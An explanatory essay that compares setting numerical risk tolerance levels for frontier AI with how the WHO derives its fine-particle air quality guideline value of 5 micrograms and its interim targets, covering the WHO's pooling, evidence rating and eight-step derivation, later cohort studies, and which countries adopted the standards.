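# Setting risk tolerance levels for frontier AI with health-style guideline values and interim targets

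## What risk tolerance levels and interim targets are

A risk tolerance level is a stated amount of risk that an activity must not exceed. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such levels for decades, and governments and companies now want something comparable for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at any given time. Health bodies instead publish guideline values, which are recommended limits on exposure to a pollutant. For places where exposure is far above the limit, they add interim targets, which are looser values that a government can reach first.

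The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a yearly average of no more than 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of outdoor air. WHO (2021) set that figure in its global air quality guidelines, while stating that nobody can yet identify a risk-free level of exposure from the available evidence. Most developers of frontier AI instead name dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, such as skill at cyber attack, and promise extra safeguards for any model that has them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these capabilities serve as a proxy for risk, and that the frameworks mostly do not state how likely and how severe a harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.

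The WHO's guideline value is not a level of acceptable risk, so it is not a direct model for AI regulators who want to set a numerical risk tolerance level.

### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the British government's definition of frontier AI: general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. Its examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, have long since been surpassed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a broader definition, which includes leading models in specialised fields and the agents and robots that developers build on top of such models. It sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used in training, so a limit written for "frontier AI" will apply to different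 systems from one year to the next as the technology advances. The WHO's task is easier because fine particles (PM2.5) have a fixed definition: airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, whatever their chemistry, which varies from place to place.

Three kinds of harm dominate the discussion. The first is cyber attacks. AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminals and state-associated groups already use them in attacks. The second is biological and chemical weapons. AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to making them, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside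 anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert talks at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, reports that developers' frameworks concentrate on roughly these three areas. Some of the experts there warned against groupthink in choosing them.

### Risk, tolerance levels and capability thresholds

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a company that releases a model might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious user acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Some management standards define risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lucky outcome also counts as risk. Koessler and colleagues count only harms as risk. Decision-makers consider benefits afterwards, when they decide how much risk is worth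 accepting.

A risk tolerance level, also called a risk threshold or risk acceptance criterion, puts a ceiling on that quantity. In American aviation, the ceiling on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A tolerance level has to specify a scenario, a severity and a probability. It also needs a unit of time or activity, because one in a billion per flight-hour is a very different limit from one in a billion per year.

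A risk tolerance level also needs to specify which risk it limits. Older safety-critical industries usually look at residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Many AI developers look at marginal risk, the risk a system adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines in use, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice matters because small increases can add up. If a company may add one percentage point of risk per release, measured against its last release, it could add ten points over ten releases without breaking the rule.

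A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon. Developers have good reason to like such thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities far more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm. Yet the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. The risk can therefore grow or shrink while the threshold stays fixed, and a threshold can be too lax or too strict. Koessler and colleagues note that a developer who considers only whether a capability could cause disaster, not how likely it is to do so, may set the threshold too strictly. For now, they recommend that companies define risk tolerance levels, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those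 thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

### Guideline values, interim targets and the curve underneath

A guideline value is a non-binding numerical limit on exposure that a health body recommends. Each value applies to a specific averaging time. For fine particles, the WHO recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre and has a separate, higher value for a single day. An air quality standard, which a government can enforce, must also specify details such as how to take measurements and handle the data, and it may allow a certain number of days above the limit.

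The guideline value is based on an exposure-response function, the curve that relates the amount of exposure to the amount of harm (usually called a concentration-response function for air pollution). The studies that WHO relied on for long-term exposure to fine particles found a relative risk of death of 1.08 for every additional 10 micrograms per cubic metre. This means that a population breathing air with 15 micrograms per cubic metre will have about 8% more non-accidental deaths than an otherwise similar population breathing air with 5.

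The WHO's experts defined the guideline value as the lowest exposure above which they are confident that harm increases. They declined to set it by deciding how many extra deaths to accept, though an official could do that with a curve like that, which has no point where harm is known to begin. Below the guideline value, the evidence of harm is weaker. COMEAP, the committee that advises the British government on the health effects of air pollution, cautioned against reading this as safety. COMEAP (2022) warned that the WHO's values are not thresholds below which pollution does no harm, and that further reductions would probably still improve health. The committee added that studies have found no safe threshold for a whole population, but that an individual may well have one, which probably shifts with age and health.

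A guideline value of this kind therefore shows how far the evidence reaches, whereas a risk tolerance level is a decision about how much risk people should have to accept. WHO says explicitly that its approach avoids defining an accepted level of risk, partly because such a level would conflict with the law in countries whose clean air acts allow no harm from pollution. National or local authorities consider costs, local conditions and politics later, when they make policy. Applying the method to AI unchanged would, at best, identify the lowest level of capability at which experts are confident that harm rises, and someone would still have to decide how much of that harm to tolerate.

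An interim target is a value above the guideline value that serves as a step towards it. For fine particles, the highest interim target is a yearly average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, seven times the guideline value. A country at 60 can plan to reach 35 within a realistic time, but it might make no plan at all if asked to reach 5. Each target corresponds to a particular reduction in health risk, so officials can see what they gain by reaching it. The WHO describes the targets as steps towards the guideline value and does not endorse 35 as good enough.

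### Statistical uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The figure of 1.08 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.09. This is ordinary statistical uncertainty, which more data of the same sort would reduce. The researchers agree on what they are measuring and on the direction of the effect, and they have a good idea of its size. They are less sure about the curve's exact shape, since some evidence suggests that risk rises more steeply at low concentrations than at high ones.

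*The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) uses a coin toss to distinguish kinds of uncertainty. No amount of study will tell you how a single toss of a fair coin will land, but if you do not know whether the coin is fair, you can find out by tossing it many times. Uncertainty is called deep when something might in principle be learned but there is little prospect that experts will agree on how to quantify what they do not know.

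Under the standard definition of deep uncertainty, which *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) credits to Lempert and colleagues in 2003, experts do not know or cannot agree on at least one of the causal model, the probabilities, and the value of the possible outcomes. They can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that they cannot correct for this by lowering their confidence by a fixed amount, because the possibilities an analyst has missed may not be spread evenly, so nobody knows in which direction they would change the answer.

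Biological weapons are an example of this for AI. One expert might think that would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge, so an AI model that supplies it raises the danger sharply. Another might think that they mainly lack materials and equipment, so the same model changes little. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold attackers back. The two experts disagree about the causal model, not about the width of a confidence interval, and if the second expert is right, greater capability may hardly increase harm over the range that matters.

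Some uncertainty about AI is less deep than this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete knowledge, including a lack of historical data and the difficulty of predicting from laboratory tests how a system will behave elsewhere. It proposes tracing the pathways from hazard to harm and estimating each scenario, which should reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. The evidence is also stronger for some harms than for others. The World Internet Conference rates the evidence on cyber attacks and fraud as strong, but describes the triggers and likelihood of catastrophic risks as uncertain. A method that needs a curve is therefore more likely to work for cyber attacks and fraud than for catastrophic risks.

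Air pollution involves some deep uncertainty under the third part of the definition, because governments disagree about how much cleaner air is worth. The WHO leaves that question to them. For fine particles, the WHO can draw on broad agreement about cause and probability, which AI regulators mostly lack. Where it lacks enough data, it doesn't set a guideline value. For ultrafine particles, which are smaller still, it instead issues good practice statements, meaning advice on what to measure and what to reduce.

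Planners in climate and disaster policy make decisions under deep uncertainty using a technique called robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well across them. Ziosi and colleagues consider such techniques largely untested for frontier AI. At the Paris talks, experts from several fields doubted that anyone could set aviation-style figures for systems so new and so general in purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This reply has some force, though a general-purpose model has many more uses than a reactor.

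### Two tests for a level

Given all this, we can reasonably ask that a risk level for AI be defensible and revisable, but not that it be correct.

A level is defensible if its derivation is explicit and survives criticism. An outsider should be able to follow the steps from the evidence to the number and see where a value judgement came in. According to the OECD, the experts in Paris cautioned that a threshold expressed as a probability can conceal the judgements inside it, because it looks like a measurement. A derivation survives criticism if it contains an answer for an informed critic who asks why the figure is not twice as high, or half, even if the critic still disagrees. A figure that a committee chose because it sounded prudent is not defensible, even if it later turns out to be about right.

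A level is revisable if there is a known procedure for changing it in response to new evidence. The WHO lowered its guideline value for fine particles from 10 micrograms in its 2005 edition to 5 now, after studies in countries with fairly clean air found harm at lower exposures than researchers had examined before. The need for revisable levels is more pressing in AI, where policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Revisable levels make acting early less risky because policymakers can correct them later.

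The procedure for revising a limit must exist before the evidence arrives. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and a limit that a company can rewrite at that point does not constrain it. A limit can be well justified and still lack a revision procedure, as when a legislature writes a carefully argued figure into a statute with no means of updating it, and the figure becomes outdated after a few years. A company might also review its limits every six months by a published routine but never explain where the original numbers came from.

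## How the WHO turns exposure studies into a guideline value

In 2021, WHO published its procedure together with the results for the first time, so an outsider can follow the figure of 5 micrograms from the opening question to the final rounding. Forastiere, who sat on the guideline development group for the new edition, writes in *WHO Air Quality Guidelines, 2021* that the 2005 edition was based on narrative reviews and expert opinion, with no clear protocol. For the new edition, this group of experts put each pollutant through a sequence of steps that a working group had written in advance. A few of those steps require most of the judgement, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

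### The review question

Clinical guidelines usually start from a question in a set form: in a given population, does a treatment change a given outcome, compared with some alternative? For air pollution, WHO replaced the treatment with an exposure and added the kind of study it would accept. The result is called a PECOS question, which stands for population, exposure, comparator, outcome and study design.

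For long-term exposure to fine particles, the population is people of all ages in all countries, including those with heart or lung disease. The exposure is months or years of breathing ambient air, so studies of only workplace exposure do not qualify. The comparator is a lower level of the same pollutant. The outcomes are death from all non-accidental causes and, separately, death from circulatory disease, respiratory disease and lung cancer. The evidence comes mostly from cohort studies, which follow large numbers of people for years and compare death rates in more and less polluted places, after adjusting for factors such as age and income. Reviewers excluded studies that had only area averages and no data on individuals.

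The question covers both how much the risk rises for each additional microgram and "the lowest concentration that produces a measurable increase in risk". The WHO bases the guideline value almost entirely on that lowest concentration.

Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* that death is a convenient outcome because researchers can hardly misclassify it. Using death as the outcome leaves out slower harms such as diabetes and dementia, which the paper lists among the diseases linked to air pollution. The expert group had no reason to think that including more outcomes would have changed the values much, and none of the many outside reviewers of the draft offered a counterexample.

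### Pooling the studies

WHO commissioned six systematic reviews, including one on particles and long-term mortality. For that review, Jie Chen and Gerard Hoek searched the literature up to autumn 2018 and pooled 25 studies of fine particles and non-accidental death.

Cohort studies report their results in different units, so reviewers first convert each one to the same increment. Orellano, Kasdagli and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, an update of that review which WHO also commissioned, give the formula:

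RR per 10 µg = exp( ln(RR reported) × 10 / increment reported )

For example, a relative risk of 1.041 per 5 micrograms in a Canadian study becomes 1.041 squared, or about 1.084, per 10 micrograms.

The reviewers then take a weighted average of the logarithms. Each study's weight is 1 / (s² + τ²), where s is the study's standard error and τ² is the variance of the true effect from place to place. The s² term gives precise studies more influence. Including τ² makes this a random-effects analysis, which allows that particles may do different amounts of damage in Rome and in rural Canada, and keeps one very large study from dominating the average. For fine particles, this produced the figure of 1.08 per 10 micrograms.

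This calculation assumes that the logarithm of risk rises in a straight line with exposure. The pooled figure is therefore an average slope across all the exposures studied, from very clean to quite dirty air, and cannot show whether the slope persists at 4 or 5 micrograms. To check that, the experts had to look at curves from individual studies, which four of the six studies with the lowest exposures had published. WHO trusts the largest, an American study, most and reports that the curves generally remain linear down to very low concentrations or get somewhat steeper there.

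### Rating the certainty of the evidence

WHO rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low using GRADE, a system from clinical medicine. In standard GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and all other evidence starts at low. Nearly all the evidence on air pollution would therefore start at low, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to breathe dirty air for twenty years. A working group adapted GRADE for the guidelines so that observational studies start at moderate. They do not start at high because of the risk of unmeasured confounding. For instance, people in polluted districts may also smoke more, and many cohorts drawn from official records have no data on smoking.

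From that starting point, reviewers can lower the rating by one or two levels on any of five grounds:

- a risk of bias across the studies
- evidence that bears only indirectly on the question
- results that are inconsistent between studies
- an imprecise pooled estimate
- signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were likelier to reach print

They can raise it by one level on any of three:

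- an effect too large for confounding to explain easily
- plausible confounders that would have hidden an effect, not created one
- a gradient, in which risk rises with concentration

Orellano and colleagues rated the evidence on fine particles and all-cause death. They started at moderate, found no reason to lower the rating, and raised it one level to high because of the gradient. Both the decision not to lower it and the decision to raise it are open to challenge. Their 80% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new population would probably fall, ran from 0.966 to 1.241. It includes 1, which means no effect, and under their own rule that is a warning of inconsistency. They did not lower the rating because the individual studies pointed consistently towards harm and because some variation is normal in observational research. They raised it for the gradient because the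 main analysis found a positive and significant association. By that reasoning, any pollutant with a significant slope would be rated one level higher, because the analysis assumes a straight line from the start.

One could reasonably rate the certainty of this evidence as only moderate, but that would not change the guideline value, because the expert group required no more than moderate certainty to set one.

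The adapted rating measures only how sure we can be that the true association between particles and deaths lies within a certain range. It does not cover whether particles cause the deaths. To judge causation, the group relied on assessments by national bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Health Canada and COMEAP.

### The eight steps, worked for fine particles

WHO sets out eight steps for deriving a long-term value from the pooled evidence. The results below are WHO's for the annual average of fine particles.

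1. Assess the relative risk and, where studies provide one, the curve. The group normally goes on only if the 95% confidence interval excludes 1 and certainty is at least moderate. It allowed itself exceptions in borderline cases, since none of these pollutants has any known health benefit. Fine particles passed easily, at 1.08 and high certainty.

2. Determine the lowest exposure in the studies. Reviewers could obtain or calculate a 5th percentile of exposure for 18 of the 25 studies. The five lowest were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 micrograms, which average 4.2. The study at 6.7 had found no effect, however, and the one at 4.8 had found none below 8 micrograms. As a check, the group dropped both and brought in the two next lowest, at 7.1 and 7.8. The average rose to 4.9.

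3. Decide the smallest increase in harm that matters. The group decided that any increase does.

4. Find the concentration at which that increase begins. Given step 3, this is simply the result of step 2, a range of 4.2 to 4.9. The group concluded that the data supported a value of no more than 5.

5. Repeat the exercise for the other outcomes and take the lowest value. The relative risks were higher for specific causes of death: 1.11 for circulatory disease, 1.10 for respiratory disease and 1.12 for lung cancer. The averages of the five lowest exposures came out between 4.0 and 4.3, or between 4.1 and 6.2 if the group counted only studies that had found a positive association. It judged that these also supported no more than 5.

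6. Look again at the certainty of the evidence at low exposures. The GRADE rating covers all the studies together, so the group checked separately whether any of the lowest-exposure studies had a high risk of bias. None did.

7. Consider newer evidence. Adding studies published between autumn 2018 and summer 2020 left the pooled estimate exactly where it was. A separate analysis of 41 cohorts had also found a nearly straight line from 2.4 to 80 micrograms.

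8. Reconsider causation. National bodies still classed the links between particles and death as causal or likely causal.

Step 8 is a weaker filter than it sounds. WHO reports that the EPA and Health Canada both judged the long-term link between nitrogen dioxide and total mortality to be only "suggestive", but WHO still set an annual value for nitrogen dioxide. The group had included that outcome at the start because death is so severe.

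The rounding is also debatable. The main average of 4.2 and the range of 4.0 to 4.3 for specific causes of death would both round to 4. The figure of 5 matches the check that left out the two no-effect studies better than it matches the main calculation, and one could reasonably argue for 4.

The WHO calculates the guideline value from how clean the air was in the places that researchers studied, not from the relative risk of 1.08. The value would still have been 5 if the relative risk had been 1.03 or 1.30, given the same studies and the same certainty. The strength of the effect helps to decide whether a pollutant gets a guideline value at all.

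### Why the 5th percentile, and why any increase counts

In a study whose 5th percentile is 3.0 micrograms, one participant in twenty breathed air cleaner than that. The study has less data below this level, so the confidence interval around the curve is wider. A value based on the lowest exposure would depend on a handful of people, perhaps in a few unusual places. WHO allows a higher percentile if a study is too small to be informative at the 5th. It also did not want to rely on any single study.

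This is a good argument for using some low percentile, but not for the 5th in particular. There is also no formula for how many studies to average. WHO calls the selection a pragmatic choice, made to fit the amount of evidence for each pollutant. The choice has a moderate effect on the result. Averaging only the three lowest studies would give 3.2 micrograms, and averaging all seven that the group used in at least one of its two calculations would give 5.2.

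Step 3 contains the largest value judgement in the procedure, and the group made it before looking at the numbers. It set the smallest increase in harm that matters at zero, because zero comes closest to the ideal of a guideline value based on health alone. If the curve is still rising at the lowest exposure for which there is good evidence, any further exposure brings some further harm, and lung experts have no special authority to say how much harm is too little to matter.

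If the group had decided that only an increase in deaths of at least 1% was relevant, the starting point would have moved up from between 4.2 and 4.9 micrograms to between 5.5 and 6.2, because at a relative risk of 1.08 per 10 micrograms, deaths rise by 1% for about every 1.3 micrograms. The guideline value would then have depended on the slope of the curve and allowed for some increase in deaths. The group chose zero, so it didn't have to decide how large an increase to tolerate when setting the annual value.

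### How the 24-hour value follows from the annual one

WHO did not repeat the procedure with studies of daily pollution and daily deaths. Concentrations on the cleanest days in these studies are often very low, so a daily limit set at the 5th percentile would have been well below the annual one. It would also have been hard to act on, because day-to-day changes depend largely on the weather.

The group therefore estimated how polluted the worst days would be in a city that meets the annual value of 5 micrograms. It used the 99th percentile of daily concentrations, which a city exceeds on three or four days a year, because the single worst day varies too erratically from year to year. In data from 384 cities, the 99th percentile averaged 3.05 times the long-term mean. The group multiplied the annual value by three to get the 24-hour value of 15 micrograms.

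The group then checked what this would mean for health. Studies of daily deaths give a relative risk of 1.0065 per 10 micrograms, so about 0.65% more people die on a day at 15 micrograms than on a day at 5. WHO considers these extra deaths a very small part of the total burden, because such days are rare where the annual average is low.

For the short-term values, the group accepts some increase in harm, most clearly for carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide has no annual value to start from, so the group worked from a daily level at which it expected hospital admissions for heart attacks to be about 5% higher. It again judged the overall burden small because few days would be that bad. COMEAP describes the daily values for carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide as posing a level of risk similar to that of the daily values for other pollutants. Comparing risks in this way is close to the kind of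 judgement the group avoided for annual exposure.

### What the WHO declines to set

For annual exposure, the group defined the guideline value by its confidence in harm, rather than by a safe level or an accepted level of risk. WHO cites the American Clean Air Act as an example of a law that an accepted level of risk would break, since the Act requires standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Defining the value by confidence in harm also meant that the group did not have to make claims about exposures lower than those for which it had solid evidence.

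The WHO guidelines are inconsistent about thresholds. According to the glossary, harmful effects are assumed to be absent or minimal below a guideline value. According to the methods chapter, the starting point for a guideline value is not a threshold and only marks where certainty declines. The methods chapter better reflects how the experts worked.

Anyone can also calculate the risk at the guideline value. If the straight line continues down to zero, a population exposed to 5 micrograms has about 4% more non-accidental deaths than it would with no fine particles in the air. The group used such calculations to compare the values for different pollutants, but not to set them. A government that adopts 5 as its legal limit accepts that 4% increase, or whatever the true figure is, even if no official document mentions it.

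If the evidence is of low or very low certainty, the group sets no guideline value. It allowed for a conditional value as a precaution when exposure is widespread and the harm is severe, but never set one, because the evidence for all six pollutants it assessed this way reached at least moderate certainty.

The group set no guideline values for three other kinds of particle: black carbon (the soot-like part of particle pollution), ultrafine particles (up to 0.1 micrometres across) and dust from deserts and sandstorms. People who breathe these almost always breathe other particles too, and the group found no clear quantitative evidence of the three kinds' independent effects on health. It issued good practice statements instead.

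WHO normally issues such a statement when experts are confident that an action will do far more good than harm and a full set of systematic reviews would be a poor use of resources. For example, experts can be sure that a city should measure its soot and cut emissions without knowing how many deaths the soot causes.

For black carbon, the statements recommend systematic measurement, inventories of emissions, measures to reduce them and, where appropriate, local standards. For dust, they recommend forecasting and early warning, research on long-term effects, planting to control wind erosion, and street cleaning after severe storms in dense, dry cities. The statement on ultrafine particles also includes figures: fewer than 1,000 particles per cubic centimetre over 24 hours counts as low, and more than 10,000 as high. The group offers these figures to help officials decide which sources to tackle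 first, not as limits on exposure.

COMEAP points out that no comparable peer-reviewed systematic review supports the good practice statements. It thinks toxicology can guide further work where population studies are lacking, as with ultrafine particles. The WHO group did not assess toxicology separately for any pollutant and considered it only through the national bodies' assessments.

### Does the derivation survive criticism?

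The most obvious weakness is that two of the five studies behind the average of 4.2 found no harm at low concentrations. The group addressed this with the check in step 2, which replaced those two studies and still gave an average below 5, at 4.9. That resolves the problem with the arithmetic, but the replacement studies have 5th percentiles above 7 micrograms, so they provide little evidence about effects at 5. Without the two no-effect studies, the direct evidence at that level comes mainly from the studies at 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5, all of which followed Canadians. The average of 4.9 falls in the gap between these three studies, in very clean air, and the two replacements, in somewhat dirtier air.

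COMEAP was satisfied nonetheless. In its January 2022 *Advice on health evidence relevant to setting PM2.5 targets*, the committee noted that it had already singled out the study with a 5th percentile of 3.0 before the WHO published its new value, and that the association in that study continued at those low concentrations. It was less confident in the benefits of going below 5, because few studies include many people who live in such clean air, but it still strongly supported a reduction to 5 or lower on health grounds.

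A deeper objection is that a 5th percentile depends on where researchers happened to work. If Canada had kept poorer records, the value for fine particles would probably be higher, although the particles would be just as harmful. The guidelines' annual value for PM10, which also includes coarser particles up to 10 micrometres, is an example of this problem. In 2005 the WHO assumed that PM10 concentrations are typically about twice those of fine particles, which would now imply a value of 10. This time the group used only studies that had measured PM10 directly, and set the value at 15. The WHO concedes that in most practical circumstances its PM10 value protects people less than its value for fine particles.

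This definition also means that the value will tend to fall as the air improves. Future cohorts will include more people exposed to only 2 or 3 micrograms per cubic metre, and if their death rates still rise with exposure, the same eight steps will produce a smaller number. The group would not see this as a fault, because a value defined by confidence should change as the evidence does. But the value therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a pollutant is, and it shouldn't be used to compare two pollutants.

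### What cohort studies have found since 2021

Research published since the guidelines strengthens the case that fine particles kill people, but makes the risk near 5 micrograms less clear. Orellano and colleagues pooled 52 studies of all-cause mortality, about twice as many as the original review, and found a relative risk of 1.095 per 10 micrograms (confidence interval 1.064 to 1.127). This estimate is higher than the original review's 1.08, but its confidence interval is wider despite the extra studies, and results vary greatly between studies.

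Boogaard and colleagues bring together three very large projects that the Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, funded to study clean air. All three found more deaths at higher exposures, even below the American limit at the time of 12 micrograms.

| Project | People | Increase in deaths per 5 µg, all participants | Increase in deaths per 5 µg, those below 12 µg |
|---|---|---|---|
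| Canada | 7.1 million | 4% | 3% |
| United States, older people | 68.5 million | 3% to 4% | 11% to 17% |
| Europe, pooled cohorts | 325,000 | 13% | 30% |
| Europe, national records | 28 million | 5% | 10% |

None of the projects found a threshold. In Canada the association continued down to about 4 micrograms. In both Canada and Europe, the curve was steeper at low concentrations than at high ones. These findings support the WHO's value and the view that harm continues below it.

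But the association disappeared when the Canadian researchers looked only at people exposed to less than 10 micrograms, about 70% of their sample. Restricting the range makes an effect harder to detect because it removes much of the contrast between clean and dirty places. Still, the restricted sample included about five million people, and Canadian cohorts supplied the three lowest exposures in the WHO's calculation. Results also varied between regions of Canada in ways that lifestyle, population characteristics and access to health care did not explain.

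*Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* (Hess and Chan, 2025) examined even lower exposures. Hess and Chan used records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to compare 2.8 million people who died in 2015 and 2016 with ten times as many who were alive at the time. In the cleanest tenth of the exposure range, at or below 4.68 micrograms, the odds of death rose by 1.3% for each additional microgram. When they separated these results by race, they found the increase only among Native Americans, who made up about 3% of the deaths in that group. Without Native Americans, the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

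Hess and Chan offer several explanations. Native Americans may be more vulnerable because of poverty, poor health care and higher rates of chronic disease, or the particles where they live may be more toxic. The exposure estimates may also be wrong, since the models perform badly in the mountainous West and tribal lands have few monitors to check them against. If Native Americans are more vulnerable, the finding is a reason to keep reducing pollution below 5, because the benefit would go to people who are already worse off, but if the exposure estimates are wrong, the finding is evidence of very little.

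Other studies do find harm at these levels. *Breathing in harm*, a recent medical review, cites an Australian cohort study that linked exposure of around 4.5 micrograms to higher mortality, particularly among women. *Long-term exposure to ambient PM2.5 and mortality*, a 2025 Canadian study, analysed one population in two ways. It compared different people with each other, as cohort studies usually do, and it compared each person with themselves at different times, which removes confounding by anything about a person that doesn't change. Both methods showed higher mortality with higher exposure, but they differed on the size of the effect and the shape of the curve.

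These mixed results are roughly what one would expect near the lowest level at which the WHO is confident of harm. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size at 4 or 5 micrograms depends on the country, the statistical method and perhaps the people studied, so the WHO's decision to average several studies looks wise.

### Other pollutants and natural dust

COMEAP points out that the guideline values rest on models that consider one pollutant at a time, although traffic and industry emit many together. More data on fine particles alone would not solve this problem. COMEAP concludes that the association for each pollutant probably reflects the others to some extent, and that cutting several of them would bring greater benefits than cutting one. The WHO group had looked at studies that adjust for a second pollutant and, according to COMEAP, was satisfied that independent associations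 remained. However, the Canadian estimate for fine particles shrank after researchers adjusted for ozone. The guideline value of 5 is therefore partly a limit on a mixture of pollutants, and fine particles serve as the marker for that mixture.

In *The International Global Atmospheric Chemistry project comments*, atmospheric chemists Paton-Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) object that the WHO set its values without considering background levels, which it mentions in a single sentence. They cite an estimate that only 0.001% of the world's population breathes air that meets the annual value for fine particles. Natural dust and fires alone could put more than half of humanity above that value. The chemists also warn that some cities may be unable to meet both the nitrogen dioxide and ozone values, because reducing nitrogen dioxide can increase ozone.

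The WHO leaves feasibility to governments, and COMEAP likewise notes that the guideline values take no account of it. Leaving it out is reasonable when deriving the values, since particles harm the lungs whether or not a government can control them. But it is less helpful to an official in a dusty country who has to choose a goal. Paton-Walsh and colleagues agree that any reduction in pollution improves health, and suggest that in many places one of the WHO's interim targets would be a more appropriate goal than the guideline value.

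## How interim targets work and how the values get revised

Almost everyone in the world breathes air that exceeds the WHO's guideline value for fine particles, so the interim targets are more useful to most governments in practice. The WHO introduced these targets in its 2005 edition. A chapter of the 2000 edition, *Use of the guidelines in protecting public health*, had already noted that a country might have several standards, with a strict one based on health effects as the long-term goal and laxer interim ones to meet sooner. But each country had to work out its own figures. The WHO supplied them in 2005 because its working group feared that governments with very dirty air would dismiss the guideline value as unrealistic.

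### How the WHO chose the steps

The annual interim targets for fine particles are 35, 25, 15 and 10 micrograms per cubic metre. The first three date from 2005, and the 2021 edition kept them without a separate review of the evidence. WHO says it kept them because they had proved practical and were familiar. Pollution controls could achieve them, and several countries had standards equal to some of them. Officials, campaigners and scientists in poorer countries had used them for 15 years, and WHO thought new figures would only confuse people. The fourth target, 10, was the guideline value in 2005 and became an interim target when the 2021 edition lowered the guideline value to 5.

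The group chose targets for other pollutants in much the same way. For long-term exposure to ozone, it picked 100 micrograms because many parts of the world already achieve that, and 70 because a widely used measure of ozone exposure counts only the ozone above that level. For nitrogen dioxide, it took the old guideline value of 40 as the first target and added 30 and 20 as steps toward the new value of 10. The only target for carbon monoxide is the WHO's existing guideline value for indoor air.

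An interim target needs less evidence than a guideline value because it isn't meant to mark where harm begins. Nobody could show from the health evidence that the second step for fine particles should be 25 rather than 22 or 28. The best defence of 25 is that a country needs a reachable figure between 35 and 15, and a round number officials already know will do as well as any other.

The WHO sets no dates for the steps. It wants countries to reach the guideline value as quickly as they can, but doesn't say how long a country may reasonably stay at 35 or which countries should start at which step.

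### The risk at each step

For each target, the WHO calculates how many people would die compared with a similar population at the guideline value, whose deaths it sets at 100. The calculation uses the relative risk of 1.08 for every additional 10 micrograms:

deaths = 100 + 8 × (target − 5) / 10

| Step | Annual average (µg/m³) | 24-hour value (µg/m³) | Calculation for the annual average | Deaths |
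|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim target 1 | 35 | 75 | 100 + 8 × 3 | 124 |
| Interim target 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 + 8 × 2 | 116 |
| Interim target 3 | 15 | 37.5 | 100 + 8 × 1 | 108 |
| Interim target 4 | 10 | 25 | 100 + 8 × 0.5 | 104 |
| Guideline value | 5 | 15 | 100 | 100 |

A country with 100,000 non-accidental deaths a year at 35 would have about 93,500 at 25 and about 80,600 at 5, other things being equal. An official can then estimate how many deaths each step would prevent before deciding what to spend on it.

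The figures are approximate. The WHO adds 8 points for each 10 micrograms, whereas the model behind the relative risk multiplies by 1.08 each time. Multiplying would give 126 at the first target and 117 at the second, and would leave the other two unchanged. The uncertainty in the relative risk makes a larger difference. At the ends of its confidence interval, 1.06 and 1.09, the WHO's method gives 118 and 127 for the first target.

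The shape of the curve matters more. WHO cautions that the relationship may not be linear at higher concentrations. If risk rises faster in clean air than in dirty air, as some evidence suggests, the step from 35 to 25 saves fewer lives than the table shows and the last steps save more. A country that settled at 10 would then miss out on more than the 4 points shown.

The WHO also used curved functions to estimate what the targets would have achieved in 2016. If average exposure everywhere had met the fourth target, deaths attributed to fine particles would have been 47.8% lower worldwide and 57% lower in the WHO's South-East Asia region. Meeting only the first target would have cut these deaths by 20% in that region. These percentages cover only deaths attributed to particles, so they are much larger than the differences in the table, which cover all non-accidental deaths. They are also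 projections and do not measure whether any country improved its air because of a target.

### Which countries adopted which steps

The WHO and the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute found that 117 countries had a standard for at least one pollutant and 53 had none, with no information for the other 24. In the WHO's European region, 50 of 53 countries had standards, compared with 17 of 47 in its African region. Only seven countries had adopted the WHO's 2005 annual guideline values for particles. Governments followed its daily values more often. Among countries with a daily standard for fine particles, 21% had one that met the guideline value of the time.

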